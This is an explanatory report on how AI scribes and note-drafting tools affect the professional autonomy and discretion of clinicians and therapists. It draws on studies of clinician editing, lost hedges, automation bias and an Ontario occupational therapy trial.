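# Professional autonomy and AI documentation tools in health and social care

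## What do AI documentation tools do, and what is professional autonomy?

AI documentation tools are programs that draft professional records. A doctor, nurse, therapist or social worker supplies a recording, a transcript or typed notes, and a language model (software that generates text by predicting likely wording) produces the draft. Tools that record the conversation itself are called AI scribes, ambient scribes or, in social work, AI transcription tools. They appeal to clinicians, who spend up to half of a shift at a computer and up to half of that time on documentation, according to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*. The tools are also relevant to professional autonomy, which is practitioners' control over their own work, because writing the record is one of the points at which practitioners decide what mattered in an encounter and what to do about it.

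### From the consultation to the signed note

Suppose a 54-year-old woman sees her GP about a sore knee and mentions in passing that she has slept badly since her husband fell ill. With her permission, the GP is recording the consultation with an AI scribe. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes the stages that follow.

The microphone picks up the doctor, the patient and background noise such as a printer. The computer converts the sound into numbers by measuring the signal thousands of times a second, and speech-recognition software works out which words most probably produced those numbers. Often more than one wording fits, particularly where people interrupt each other or use medical terms. The software also has to label which speech is the doctor's and which is the patient's.

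The transcript goes to a language model with instructions about the format, and the model writes the note piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. Kuhn thinks "draft" is a better word for the result than the usual "summary", because the format instructions and the patterns in the model's training text shape the note as well as the conversation does. Each stage works only from the output of the stage before it. If the woman limped in from the waiting room and nobody mentioned it, the limp can't reach the draft, and neither can anything the GP thought but did not say aloud.

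The GP reads the draft, adds the limp, perhaps deletes a paragraph about the husband, and signs. Drafts contain errors often enough for this check to matter, and Kuhn is clear that clinicians are responsible for whatever they sign. A vendor or hospital may also keep the audio, transcript and unedited draft after the consultation, and all of these can become relevant in a lawsuit.

Older dictation software types what the doctor composes, whereas an AI scribe writes the sentences for the doctor to edit. Many products also produce more than the note. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, lists letters to patients, referrals and discharge letters, and some systems can fill in the electronic health record directly. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) asked GPs how they used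 their scribes. Of the 216 current users whose answers they analysed, 185 mentioned documentation and consultation support, and 20 described getting help with clinical decisions such as possible diagnoses, which goes beyond the tools' intended use.

### From scratch note to SOAP note

A therapist may not want a microphone in the room. Instead, she jots down a few words during the session, such as "4 hrs sleep, tearful, husband's scan Thurs, guilt". This is a scratch note, an informal memory aid that only she needs to understand. Afterwards she turns it into a SOAP note, a format that the American physician Lawrence Weed introduced in the 1960s as part of a system for organising records around the patient's problems. SOAP stands for Subjective (what the client reports, here the four hours' sleep and the guilt), Objective (what the therapist observes, here the tears), Assessment (how the therapist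 interprets this) and Plan (what happens next). An AI documentation tool can turn the typed scratch note into a SOAP note for her.

The therapist has chosen what to keep before the software receives anything, so she leaves it only the arrangement and phrasing. A GP using a scribe also lets the software choose what to keep, and can change that selection only at review. The therapist's method is still weak on the assessment, one of the four parts of a SOAP note, because her few jotted words don't show whether the client is grieving, depressed or simply exhausted. Either she adds the assessment or the language model generates one.

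### What a record is for

Most people who read a record were not at the consultation, and even the GP relies on the knee note as a memory when rereading it six weeks and hundreds of patients later. The physiotherapist who receives the referral uses it to learn what the GP found and wants. If the knee problem turns out to be more serious than it seemed and the woman complains, the note is evidence of what the GP knew and did at the time. Where insurers pay per service, they base payment on what the note documents. Regulators and inspectors read notes to judge whether a practice is safe.

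These uses call for different notes. A memory aid can be short and full of private abbreviations. Lawyers want completeness, payers want the elements that justify a billing code, and a colleague on a night shift wants the few lines that matter, which are hard to find in a long note. Somebody has to decide how much the template includes for each use. With an AI documentation tool, that person may well work for the software company or the hospital's IT department, and may never have met the practitioner who signs the note.

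### Professional autonomy

The classic account of why this kind of control matters is *Profession of Medicine* (1970) by the American sociologist Eliot Freidson. He argued that a profession differs from other occupations because it has won the right to control its own work. He separated the content of the work, such as what counts as good treatment and who is competent to give it, from its terms, such as pay and employment. Comparing the United States with England and the Soviet Union, he concluded that doctors could give up much of their control over the terms and remain a profession, as long as no outsider judged the content. He was critical of this arrangement, partly because he thought doctors had used their autonomy to avoid checking on one another.

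In the 1980s Freidson came to think that the medical profession was keeping its control while ordinary practitioners lost some of theirs, because elites of researchers and managers, many of them doctors, now set the standards for everyone else. His account fits AI documentation tools fairly well. If a hospital's chief medical information officer is a doctor and picks the note template, medicine has kept control of the note, but the doctor who signs it may have lost some.

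In 1986, Schulz and Harrison compared physicians in West Germany, Britain and the United States and broke physician autonomy down more finely, into seven components. Grosser, Düvel, Hasemann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* that researchers have never agreed on a definition. Research on nurses has the same problem. The seven-part model is useful here because it covers the organisation of the working day as well as the clinical decision.

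| Kind | Component | What can limit it, according to Schulz and Harrison | Hypothetical case with an AI documentation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and economic | Choice of specialty and practice location | Market, bureaucratic and educational restrictions | Every clinic in a town requires a scribe, so a psychiatrist who will not record sessions has to work elsewhere |
| Social and economic | Control over earnings | Fee schedules, reimbursement rates, salaried status | The tool proposes a billing code with each draft, and the clinic pays by the code |
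| Social and economic | Control over the nature and volume of tasks | Hierarchical management, contractual obligations | A manager adds two appointments to each session on the ground that notes now take less time |
| Clinical | Acceptance of patients | Rules that compel doctors to accept or reject certain patients | A practice sends patients who refuse recording to a different doctor |
| Clinical | Control over diagnosis and treatment | Clinical protocols, preset budgets, gatekeeping | The draft lists depression as a diagnosis after the GP merely wondered about it aloud |
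| Clinical | Control over evaluation of care | Peer review, medical audit, comparative outcome data | A hospital compares stored transcripts with signed notes to find doctors who leave things out |
| Clinical | Control over other professionals | Limits on managing other staff or giving them precise instructions in referrals | The referral template has no place for the exercises a GP wants the physiotherapist to use |

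Schulz and Harrison were writing about physicians. Ward nurses and council social workers seldom choose their patients or set their rate of pay, so some of these rows describe freedoms they never had. They do have room for judgement in individual cases, which is called discretion.

### Discretion and patient autonomy

Discretion is the freedom that rules and tools leave a practitioner to decide individual cases. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared it to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. A nurse who may rewrite any sentence of an AI draft has discretion over the note. But if she had no say in whether the hospital bought the tool, which headings it uses or whether managers count her edits, she has little autonomy. Conversely, surgeons who write themselves a strict checklist have used their autonomy to reduce their discretion.

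*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the standard work on discretion in public services. It argues that the decisions teachers, police officers, social workers and other face-to-face public service workers make about individual people add up to the policy the public actually gets, whatever the official policy may be. Rules cannot foresee every case, and there is never enough time or money to follow them all, so workers ration their attention and invent routines and shortcuts. Some shortcuts help the client, and others mainly help the worker get through the day. A social worker who accepts an AI draft unread is using discretion in Lipsky's sense just as much as one who rejects it because it misrepresents a mother.

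Patient autonomy is the patient's right to decide about her own care and information, including whether the GP may record her. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK GPs from August 2025, 63% of the 141 respondents who used scribes routinely asked for consent, and they reported that no more than 10% of patients refused. A patient's refusal overrides the GP's wish to use the tool, but her agreement does not determine whether an employer may require the GP to use it. Practitioners disagree about how much patients need to know. One study that Grosser and colleagues reviewed concluded that patients should have a say in the use of AI, while in another many physicians thought it unnecessary to raise the subject.

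### What research says about AI and physician autonomy

Very few studies directly examine how AI affects professional control. Grosser and colleagues searched two databases for qualitative studies of AI and physician autonomy published before November 2023. They found 369 records, included 7, and sorted the findings by the seven components of autonomy. All 7 studies covered control over tasks, over diagnosis and treatment, and over evaluation, but none covered earnings or the acceptance of patients. The reviewers warn against concluding that AI has no effect on these, since a system that helped decide which patients a doctor sees would clearly affect the acceptance of patients.

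The reviewers identified eleven narrower topics within the five remaining components and found both harms and benefits for most of them. Doctors expected AI to take over dull administrative work but also to create new work in entering data and fixing errors. They thought it might give inexperienced colleagues more certainty or erode their skills. The studies reported only harms for legal consequences, including liability for going against an AI recommendation. They reported only benefits for customisation, though just two studies raised it and the doctors in one of those did not think it necessary. Physicians in Singapore and India worried less about their autonomy where adoption was voluntary and more about overreliance where use was mandatory, a finding that matters most for tools that employers impose.

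The review covers only seven studies. Only one, published in 2020, concerned a documentation assistant, and it was based on design workshops with 16 Australian GPs. Only one, with Italian radiologists, set out to recruit people who had worked with medical AI, while most of the others showed participants descriptions or videos of possible systems. All but one had finished gathering data by the end of 2021, before today's scribes existed. The review is therefore a good record of what doctors hoped and feared. Some of those fears are still relevant. The Australian GPs worried that someone might use AI to search their past consultations for mistakes, and a stored transcript makes that much easier.

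In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, the same group (Grosser and colleagues, 2026) tried to ask about all seven components directly, and the attempt is useful mostly for where it failed. They tested an interview guide on 7 hospital physicians in Germany, 6 of them men, who had used an AI system that recommends antibiotics for sepsis. The median interview lasted 21 minutes. Most of the physicians did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, and one was emphatic about it. Some foresaw deskilling, automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) or pressure from administrators to follow the cheaper recommendation. All seven wanted the final decision to stay with the doctor.

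The benefits the interviewees named, time saved and more attention for patients, were all on the organisational side of the model, while the harms were all on the clinical side. With seven interviews this may be chance, but one would expect the same trade-off from a scribe.

The interviews produced no findings on three of the model's seven components: acceptance of patients, choice of specialty and location, and earnings. When asked about earnings, the physicians discussed whether AI would change their income, not who controls it. The researchers attribute the gaps to their questions, but also wonder whether doctors consider pay part of their autonomy. This is a reasonable concern, because if doctors do not recognise parts of the model, a survey built on all seven components will partly measure the theory rather than doctors' own idea of autonomy. The physicians were also not describing AI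 scribes, so their lack of concern about clinical autonomy applies only loosely to AI documentation tools.

### How many practitioners use AI scribes

*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout in the United States, attributes the rapid uptake of scribes largely to demand from clinicians who want relief from paperwork. Doximity, a commercial network for doctors, reports that 29% of US physicians used scribes or similar voice-based documentation tools in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in the same weeks for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* and found that over 80% used some kind of AI at work. The breakdown by task in Becker's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* shows that 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes,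 a category that includes more than scribes.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that more than half of US physicians used AI every day by November 2026. That figure includes uses unrelated to notes, such as searching the medical literature. The share using scribes at the end of 2026 was very probably above January's 29%, but the daily-use figure doesn't show by how much.

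Estimates of how many British GPs use scribes vary widely. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs currently used one, on average in 60% of their consultations, and that another 23% had used one and stopped. *Ambient AI in primary care* put current use at 14% of 1,003 GPs in August 2025. Growth in use between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but the samples also differ. Derksen and colleagues' respondents were younger than the English GP workforce and more of them were men (58% against 41%), and men in their survey were more likely to have used a scribe. However, weighting the answers raised the figure to 43%. These figures support only a range, from about one in seven GPs to two in five, and none of these surveys included nurses, therapists or social workers.

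The GPs in the larger estimate had mostly adopted their scribes informally. Among current users, 63% cited a colleague's recommendation as a reason for choosing their scribe, and 26% used one that their practice had commissioned.

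## How can a tool that only drafts notes constrain judgement?

An AI documentation tool cannot sign a note, and the practitioner may change every word of its draft. In principle she controls the record as fully as if she had typed it herself, but she can correct only what she notices. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* calls such tools "epistemic agents" because they take part in producing knowledge, though it does not credit them with intentions. It argues that whatever selects the contents of a record also shapes later decisions based on it, and that a doctor who receives a finished text may become the editor of a note she used to write.

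The most detailed evidence on this editing comes from UC Irvine Health, a university hospital system in California. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians there for about 45 minutes each about how and why they changed drafts from Abridge's AI scribe. Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties, and all but three were senior physicians. The researchers also showed them anonymised examples of edits and asked why the edits were made. They grouped the answers into four reasons.

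| Reason for editing | Primary care (of 15) | Other specialties (of 15) | All (of 30) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the record | 11 | 6 | 17 | The draft makes a bladder drug look like an inappropriate treatment for recurrent infections |
| Precision and completeness for the specialty | 12 | 13 | 25 | The clinician adds symptoms that the patient denied having |
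| Coding, legal and evidentiary needs | 12 | 13 | 25 | "Due to diabetes" becomes "likely due to" |
| Professional style and quick reading | 13 | 13 | 26 | The clinician cuts long paragraphs down to short points |

Fewer clinicians cited plain mistakes than any other reason for editing. Most of the editing they described adapted a roughly accurate text to their specialty, insurers or colleagues. The counts need some caution, because the researchers chose examples to match patterns from their earlier work, and two of the interviewees were also co-authors. Most of the invited clinicians had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, so people who had tried it and given up are largely missing.

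A companion study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compared the drafts of 200 notes by 73 clinicians with the signed versions. Of 713 edits, 40% changed details of tests and procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one category. The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it cannot show how often they signed a draft unchanged. The researchers also had no audio, so they could not tell whether an edit corrected an error or reflected a preference.

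### Fitting the visit to the software

Irvine clinicians spoke their findings aloud to get them into the draft, telling a patient that the rash was on the right arm or naming each step of an examination. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among 17 family doctors around Toronto, some of whom thought it helped patients follow what was happening.

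The patient hears everything the scribe picks up. One Toronto doctor told a woman she had a lump that needed investigation, and only afterwards typed that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. Before scribes, a doctor could type a worry like that during the visit without voicing it. Now she has to alarm the patient, remember to add it later or leave it out.

The output also has a fixed structure. The Irvine scribe produces up to four sections: history, examination, results, and assessment and plan. One specialist thought the drafts sounded like a general internist's. A clinician in psychiatry called the assessments "severely lacking", because the work depends on inferring what patients mean from what they say. Changing a drug dose is quick, but this clinician more or less has to rewrite the section.

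Sorting errors do a different kind of damage because the position of a sentence in a SOAP note shows who vouches for it. "Thyroid disease" carries more weight under Assessment than under Subjective. An Irvine clinician found their own diagnosis recorded as something the patient had said. Others found a spouse's transplant in the patient's history, or a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy that the microphone picked up when a nurse came in. In Toronto, a scribe listed heartburn as the main diagnosis after a patient mentioned it in passing.

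Omissions were the most common fault in the one pilot that counted them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at UC Davis Health rated 356 drafts of their own visits in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. Newer products may do better, but part of the problem is that doctors and patients don't say everything aloud. Fourteen of the 17 Toronto doctors said their scribes missed things nobody had needed to say. One had talked with a patient about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure, and the note left out the metastatic cancer behind all three because both of them knew about it and neither had mentioned it.

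Irvine clinicians often had to restore pertinent negatives, the absent symptoms that help rule out a disease. A headache note that omits "no fever, no stiff neck" may contain no false statements, but it lacks the evidence that the doctor considered meningitis and had grounds to dismiss it.

### How "possibly" becomes a diagnosis

Doctors often have to record diagnoses they are only partly sure of. One Irvine clinician complained that the tool turned "possibly" into a definite statement. Another found that it presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. In the companion analysis, one clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood test.

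Drafts can be too cautious as well. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections for 536 words and phrases that signal doubt or certainty. In the 6,568 sections where clinicians changed such wording within a sentence, 52% of the changes made the text more tentative and 38% made it more certain. The word list included "or" and "if", so some of these edits were probably ordinary rephrasing. The drafts therefore seem to err in both directions, overstating certainty somewhat more often than understating it.

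A drafting tool can make a possible diagnosis look definite by leaving out one word. In an invented example, a woman with six weeks of stiff, swollen fingers sees a family doctor in the United States, who says, "This is possibly rheumatoid arthritis, so I'm sending you for blood tests." In the assessment, the tool's draft lists the tests under the heading "Rheumatoid arthritis", without the word "possibly".

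The doctor can correct this in two seconds by typing "possible". Nobody who reads the note later will be as well placed to do it, because they did not hear the doubt. But the entry looks fine to her because she did mention the disease and the tests are the ones she would order for it. If she is scanning for wrong names and doses, she may well miss it.

A month later the woman sees a different doctor about a cough, and this doctor reads that she has rheumatoid arthritis. Her negative blood tests might have made the doctor question the diagnosis, but some people with rheumatoid arthritis do test negative. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, warn that an error in a signed note can spread to later notes, referrals and registries. They want researchers to follow notes after signing, which evaluations of first drafts do not do.

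The next reader of a note may also be a language model. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted unconfirmed diagnoses, worded as possibilities, into the records of hospital patients and had models summarise each stay. With the main model, the insertion put the diagnosis into 25% of summaries when it was related to the patient's condition and 16% when it was not. The summaries almost always kept the word "possible" or similar wording. A hedge that a doctor restores to a drafted note will therefore probably survive in later summaries, but if she misses the omission, those summaries will have no hedge to keep.

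The billing code also depends on the word "possible". Under US rules for outpatient visits, when a doctor only suspects a diagnosis, the coder enters the symptom instead, which here is joint pain. Without "possible" in the note, the coder has grounds to enter rheumatoid arthritis, and the mistake can raise the payment where insurers pay more for sicker patients. A careful coder might query a chronic disease with tests pending and no treatment. If nobody does, the note and the insurance claim will match, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

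### What insurers and lawyers need from the note

Billing and legal demands also shape notes that contain no errors. A neurosurgeon at Irvine checked that the history said how many weeks of physiotherapy the patient had had, because insurers want to see this before approving an operation. An oncology clinician listed far more detail about consent than anyone would say to a patient, to bill for the discussion. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case lupus turned up later.

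Doctors wrote for insurers and courts long before AI, so scribes did not create this pressure, but they do change the effort involved. When doctors typed their own notes, the extra time a long note took gave them a reason to leave out whatever had no clinical use. A scribe produces the long version first, and the doctor has to work to shorten it. Irvine clinicians did cut their drafts, which one called "too wordy and paragraphy", but on a busy day a doctor is likely to leave the draft uncut. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes a worse possibility, "hallucinated compliance", in which the software fills in standard parts of a note for checks that nobody carried out.

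### Why errors survive a read-through

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring and automation bias are reasons to expect that doctors reviewing a draft will miss errors they would never have made themselves. Most of the direct evidence concerns AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

In 2024, Shan Chen, Danielle Bitterman and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, had radiation oncologists answer simulated patient messages, first unaided and then by editing drafts from the model GPT-4. The edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies the doctors wrote alone. According to TechTarget, the researchers concluded that such drafts reduce workload only if a clinician reviews them before they are sent.

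Later work gives a more mixed picture of how doctors review AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in primary care, in which drafts increased reading time, saved no time on replying and led to longer messages. The doctors kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance, so they were not accepting the drafts blindly. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a patient portal that also found errors and unnecessary details in the drafts, which gave physicians more to edit.

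*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared the 132 drafts that clinicians used with the rest of the 1,570 they received. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, against 0.69 in the rest, so clinicians were evidently good at rejecting drafts that greeted the wrong patient or ignored the question. Some subtler faults, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. The gap for that fault was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 messages, and software counted the errors, so this is only a hint that reviewers catch visible errors but miss omissions.

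The clearest experiment on automation bias comes from radiology. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The review found no study that had tested whether fluent AI prose makes the effect stronger.

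A doctor checking a scribe's draft has an advantage over those radiologists because she was in the room and can compare the text with her memory. Anchoring is therefore probably weaker for visit notes than for mammograms, at least if she reviews the draft soon after the visit. But dangerous errors in notes are rare enough that a run of harmless drafts can make her less careful. The UC Davis physicians judged that 5.3% of drafts contained an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it.

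Some physicians in that pilot changed 2% of the words on average, while one changed 69%. Of the 960 notes with usable data, 15% were not edited. Physicians may still have read those notes, and these figures do not show whether the notes went unedited because the drafts were good or because the physicians were tired.

### The thinking that goes into writing

Writing a note forces the writer to settle what she thinks. A doctor who has to write down an assessment may find that she hasn't formed one yet. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* draws on McCoy and colleagues' argument that note-taking is part of clinical reasoning, particularly in complicated cases.

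One Toronto doctor, in a study of 17, used to glance at a half-typed note, wonder why it was so short and realise there were more questions to ask. With a scribe, the doctor notices the gap after the patient has left. Five of the 17 doctors also remembered patients less well at follow-up. An intensive care physician at UCLA, interviewed by Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues (2026) for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, called note-writing painful but said it helped to "crystallize my thinking".

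The counterargument, also made in the ethics paper, is that typing is not reasoning, and a doctor who no longer types may have more attention for the patient and the diagnosis. Twelve of the Toronto doctors reported a lighter mental load, more than twice as many as reported weaker recall. Both findings rely on self-reports, and most of the doctors had used a scribe for less than six months. The loss seems likely to depend on which part of the writing the tool takes over, with little lost when software formats a list of medicines and more when it supplies the assessment. Whether this weakens skills over the years is a separate question with its own evidence.

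### Is the right to edit enough?

Defenders of these tools can answer most of the points above by saying that clinicians can edit the drafts, and that the notes clinicians write themselves are not very good. Jalilian and colleagues interviewed 52 intensive care staff, many of whom expected scribes to give them fuller notes. They said that rich discussions on the ward round were barely recorded, and one physician sometimes remembered a missing point only after signing. None of them had used a scribe in intensive care, so these were hopes expressed after a demonstration. *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* describes a simulated ward round in which junior doctors did see the output. One thought it more detailed than anything they could have written at the bedside, while another said they would need to review everything before using it.

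Sorin and Klang acknowledge that clinicians were spreading errors by pasting old text into new notes long before AI scribes arrived. A draft can even broaden what a clinician considers. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants valued prompts about assessments they had missed, such as a risk assessment. But they worried that a summary would steer their reasoning, and one note recorded a "euphoric" mood that the patient did not have.

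The expectation that AI scribes will produce fuller notes has not held up well in testing. Sorin and Klang cite a study by Reddy and colleagues that compared 11 AI scribes with human note-writers on five standardised primary care visits. The human notes scored higher for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

Checking notes does work when people do it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a study in which checking cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a doctor who has dictated a sentence will recognise when it is transcribed wrongly. She has no such memory of an AI scribe's wording, and she cannot spot a missing sentence by looking at the page.

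Official guidance still relies heavily on this check. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents from several countries, 13 of them specifically about AI scribes. Clinician review was the central safeguard in those 13, and NHS England's guidance warned about automation bias. Yet the documents largely left undefined how a clinician should check a draft and how long the clinician should have to do it. Atiku uses "drafting fiction" for the convention that AI text is provisional until a clinician approves it, which moves the risk from the software to the person who signs. One of the documents reported a test in south-west England that found errors in every product's summaries. Accuracy also changed as suppliers updated their systems, so a clinician who has learned a tool's weak spots cannot assume they will stay the same.

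The right to edit therefore works best against errors that are easy to see and fix. It would protect the woman with swollen fingers, provided that her doctor read the assessment slowly. It helps much less when a psychiatrist has to rewrite a whole section, or when nobody remembers to restore a missing symptom. Editing also takes time, which somebody else may control. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That may still be quicker than writing the note, but for 20 patients it adds up to an hour and a half a day. If a clinic has already filled that time with extra appointments, its doctors can seldom use their right to edit.

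## What happened when therapists in Ontario tried two AI note tools?

A practitioner who has no time to correct a draft may still be able to ignore the tool and write the note herself. Several occupational therapists, who help children with everyday tasks such as eating, dressing and schoolwork, did this during a 2024 trial at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in southwestern Ontario. The centre had long waiting lists, and its internal data suggested that therapists spent about 50% more time on client-related administration than with clients. It hoped software could help them turn scratch notes into SOAP notes faster.

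*Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg, 2025) reports 30 interviews with 20 clinicians there. Ten took part in the trial and gave interviews before and after it, and the other ten gave one each. The centre helped pay for the research and its administrators recruited the participants, so the sample may lean towards staff whom managers thought suitable.

### Two tools, three weeks each

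The ten therapists first used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot running on GPT-4, for three weeks. After a week's break, they spent three weeks using a custom model that engineers at the University of Waterloo had built by further training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on KidsAbility's past notes. With both tools, therapists typed in a scratch note, received a draft in SOAP format and had to review it before filing.

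The engineers DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues (2026) give their own account of the trial in *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* and explain why they did not build an AI scribe. Much of what a therapist says to a small child only keeps the child amused, some of the children do not speak, and nobody can record in a classroom full of other pupils.

Scratch notes looked like a better source, but therapists don't usually keep them, so KidsAbility had thousands of finished notes and almost no matching scratch notes. The engineers had a larger model invent a scratch note for each finished one, using 45 real pairs as examples. The invented scratch notes were tidier than real ones, and the engineers suspect that training on them made the custom model rely on fuller input than therapists normally write.

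### Therapists without scratch notes

Kupferschmidt and colleagues found four themes in the interviews. The first was how differently the clinicians worked. Some wrote their scratch notes in full sentences, some used shorthand or symbols, and some relied on memory. Those who saw children at the centre could usually jot things down during or just after a session, and many had time to write between appointments.

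Half of the interviewees worked in schools, where the day was less orderly. One therapist kept a mental list of children to check on, spent the morning going from one to the next, and started the paperwork at about half past one. A visit often meant watching a whole class. Scratch notes from such a morning were a few memory cues, if there were any.

A tool that expands scratch notes is of little use to a therapist who has none, because by the time she has written one for the software she could have written the real note. The engineers chose typed input partly because recording was impossible in classrooms, but therapists working there had few notes to type in. The evidence that the tools suited school-based therapists least comes from those therapists' descriptions of their work. Only four of them were in the trial, and the researchers did not compare results between programmes.

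### What took the time

The researchers named their second theme after the therapists' view that "SOAP notes aren't the problem". One therapist said the problem was "the amount of things we have to do". Another was curious about the tools at first but concluded that they saved no time because the centre's other processes were so inefficient. Staff had recently moved to a new electronic record system that required a lot of repetitive clicking. One clinician filled in a pre-assessment form, a SOAP note and a consent form about the same interaction. School-based therapists also had to write separate visit notes, which one thought parents would rather get as an email.

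The engineers' figures support the therapists here. DiMaio and colleagues put the time for progress notes at about a third of the time for direct care. If all client administration takes one and a half times as long as direct care, notes make up a little over a fifth of the administration. Even a tool that wrote perfect notes instantly would leave nearly four-fifths of the administration still to be done.

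Many therapists also valued the notes. One, who saw about 60 families, most with children of two or three, relied on them to remember what she had done with whom. Another said that even an objective note has its writer's "sound", and found it strange to read one that didn't. Their regulator, the College of Occupational Therapists of Ontario, tells them in its *Standard for Record Keeping* to consider how a reader will take a phrase, such as whether a client "refused" or "declined" a service, and to sign an entry only after verifying it. The tools took over writing the notes, in which some therapists saw their professional identity, but therapists still had to fill out the duplicate forms.

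### Ways round the tools

The third theme was the wish for flexibility and control. Some therapists felt pressure to use the tools even when they thought the tools did not suit the situation. Kupferschmidt and colleagues report no formal mandate. The trial's design may have created the pressure, since DiMaio and colleagues say the therapists wrote all their SOAP notes with Copilot for three weeks and filed a form on each.

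One therapist still wrote the note unaided "maybe like 50 to 75% of the time", usually when she was flustered and had no energy to repair another draft. This is one person's recollection and doesn't show how often the other nine did the same. On their forms, the therapists reported times for 190 notes with Copilot but only 73 with the second tool, the custom model, over periods of the same length. This is weak evidence that they used the custom model less, because they may just have tired of filling in forms.

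Other therapists kept using the tools but changed what they put in. Those with sparse scratch notes wrote a second, more polished set for the software. Some typed a nearly finished SOAP note because they feared the model would invent things if given a brief one, so the tool only rearranged their sentences. One therapist who normally scribbled on paper decided that if she had to type, she might as well use SOAP format. She then edited the drafts back into her usual layout. According to DiMaio and colleagues, some therapists used Copilot only for the Subjective and Objective sections and wrote the analysis and plan themselves, because Copilot handled those poorly when it had little information.

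The last choice divides the work sensibly, because the tool arranges what the family said and the therapist saw, while the therapist, who was there, interprets it. The workarounds that required extra writing are harder to justify as a use of time, but they gave therapists more control over the content.

Few of these therapists objected to AI itself. The fourth theme, learning on both sides, includes their ideas for better uses, such as a notebook that would sort handwriting under the right headings or software that made materials for individual families. One wondered whether a model's analysis might suggest something she hadn't considered. During the trial, though, it was mostly the therapists who adapted, by learning to write for a model that did not learn from their corrections.

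### How "anxious" became "has anxiety"

One therapist reported that when she wrote that a child was anxious, the draft sometimes said that the child "has anxiety". Her wording describes how the child behaved that day, whereas the draft's reads as a disorder. The doctor whose "possibly" disappeared from a draft was entitled to diagnose arthritis, but occupational therapists in Ontario may not tell a client what disorder is causing the symptoms unless someone with that authority delegates the task. The College of Occupational Therapists of Ontario's *Controlled Acts and Delegation* uses anxiety as its example. A therapist may not say that a client seems to have generalised anxiety disorder, but may describe the restlessness and worry and suggest seeing the family doctor.

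That rule covers what therapists tell clients and their representatives, so a stray phrase in a file does not necessarily break it. But clients have a right to see their records, and a parent who read "has anxiety" in a note signed by a therapist could easily take it for a diagnosis.

The tools also put information in the wrong place. One therapist, whose notes were mostly news from the family, found that news under Plan and the Subjective section empty. Another found that things someone had reported were recorded as the therapist's own observations, and that both models left out the therapist's list of recommendations. Interviews can reveal only the errors that therapists noticed.

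### Higher ratings, but no time saved

DiMaio and colleagues had four clinicians who had not been at the sessions score 256 notes without knowing which were AI-drafted. Edited notes from the custom model scored higher than hand-written ones on clarity, completeness, relevance and organisation, and matched them on conciseness. The gap was widest for completeness, at 2.61 against 1.94 out of 3.

In *Assessment of AI-Generated Pediatric Rehabilitation SOAP-Note Quality*, Amenyo, Brown and colleagues (2025) evaluated 432 notes from KidsAbility with the same five criteria and found no significant difference. The AI-drafted notes again had higher averages, but the test compared only 16 averages, one for each rater and type of note, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

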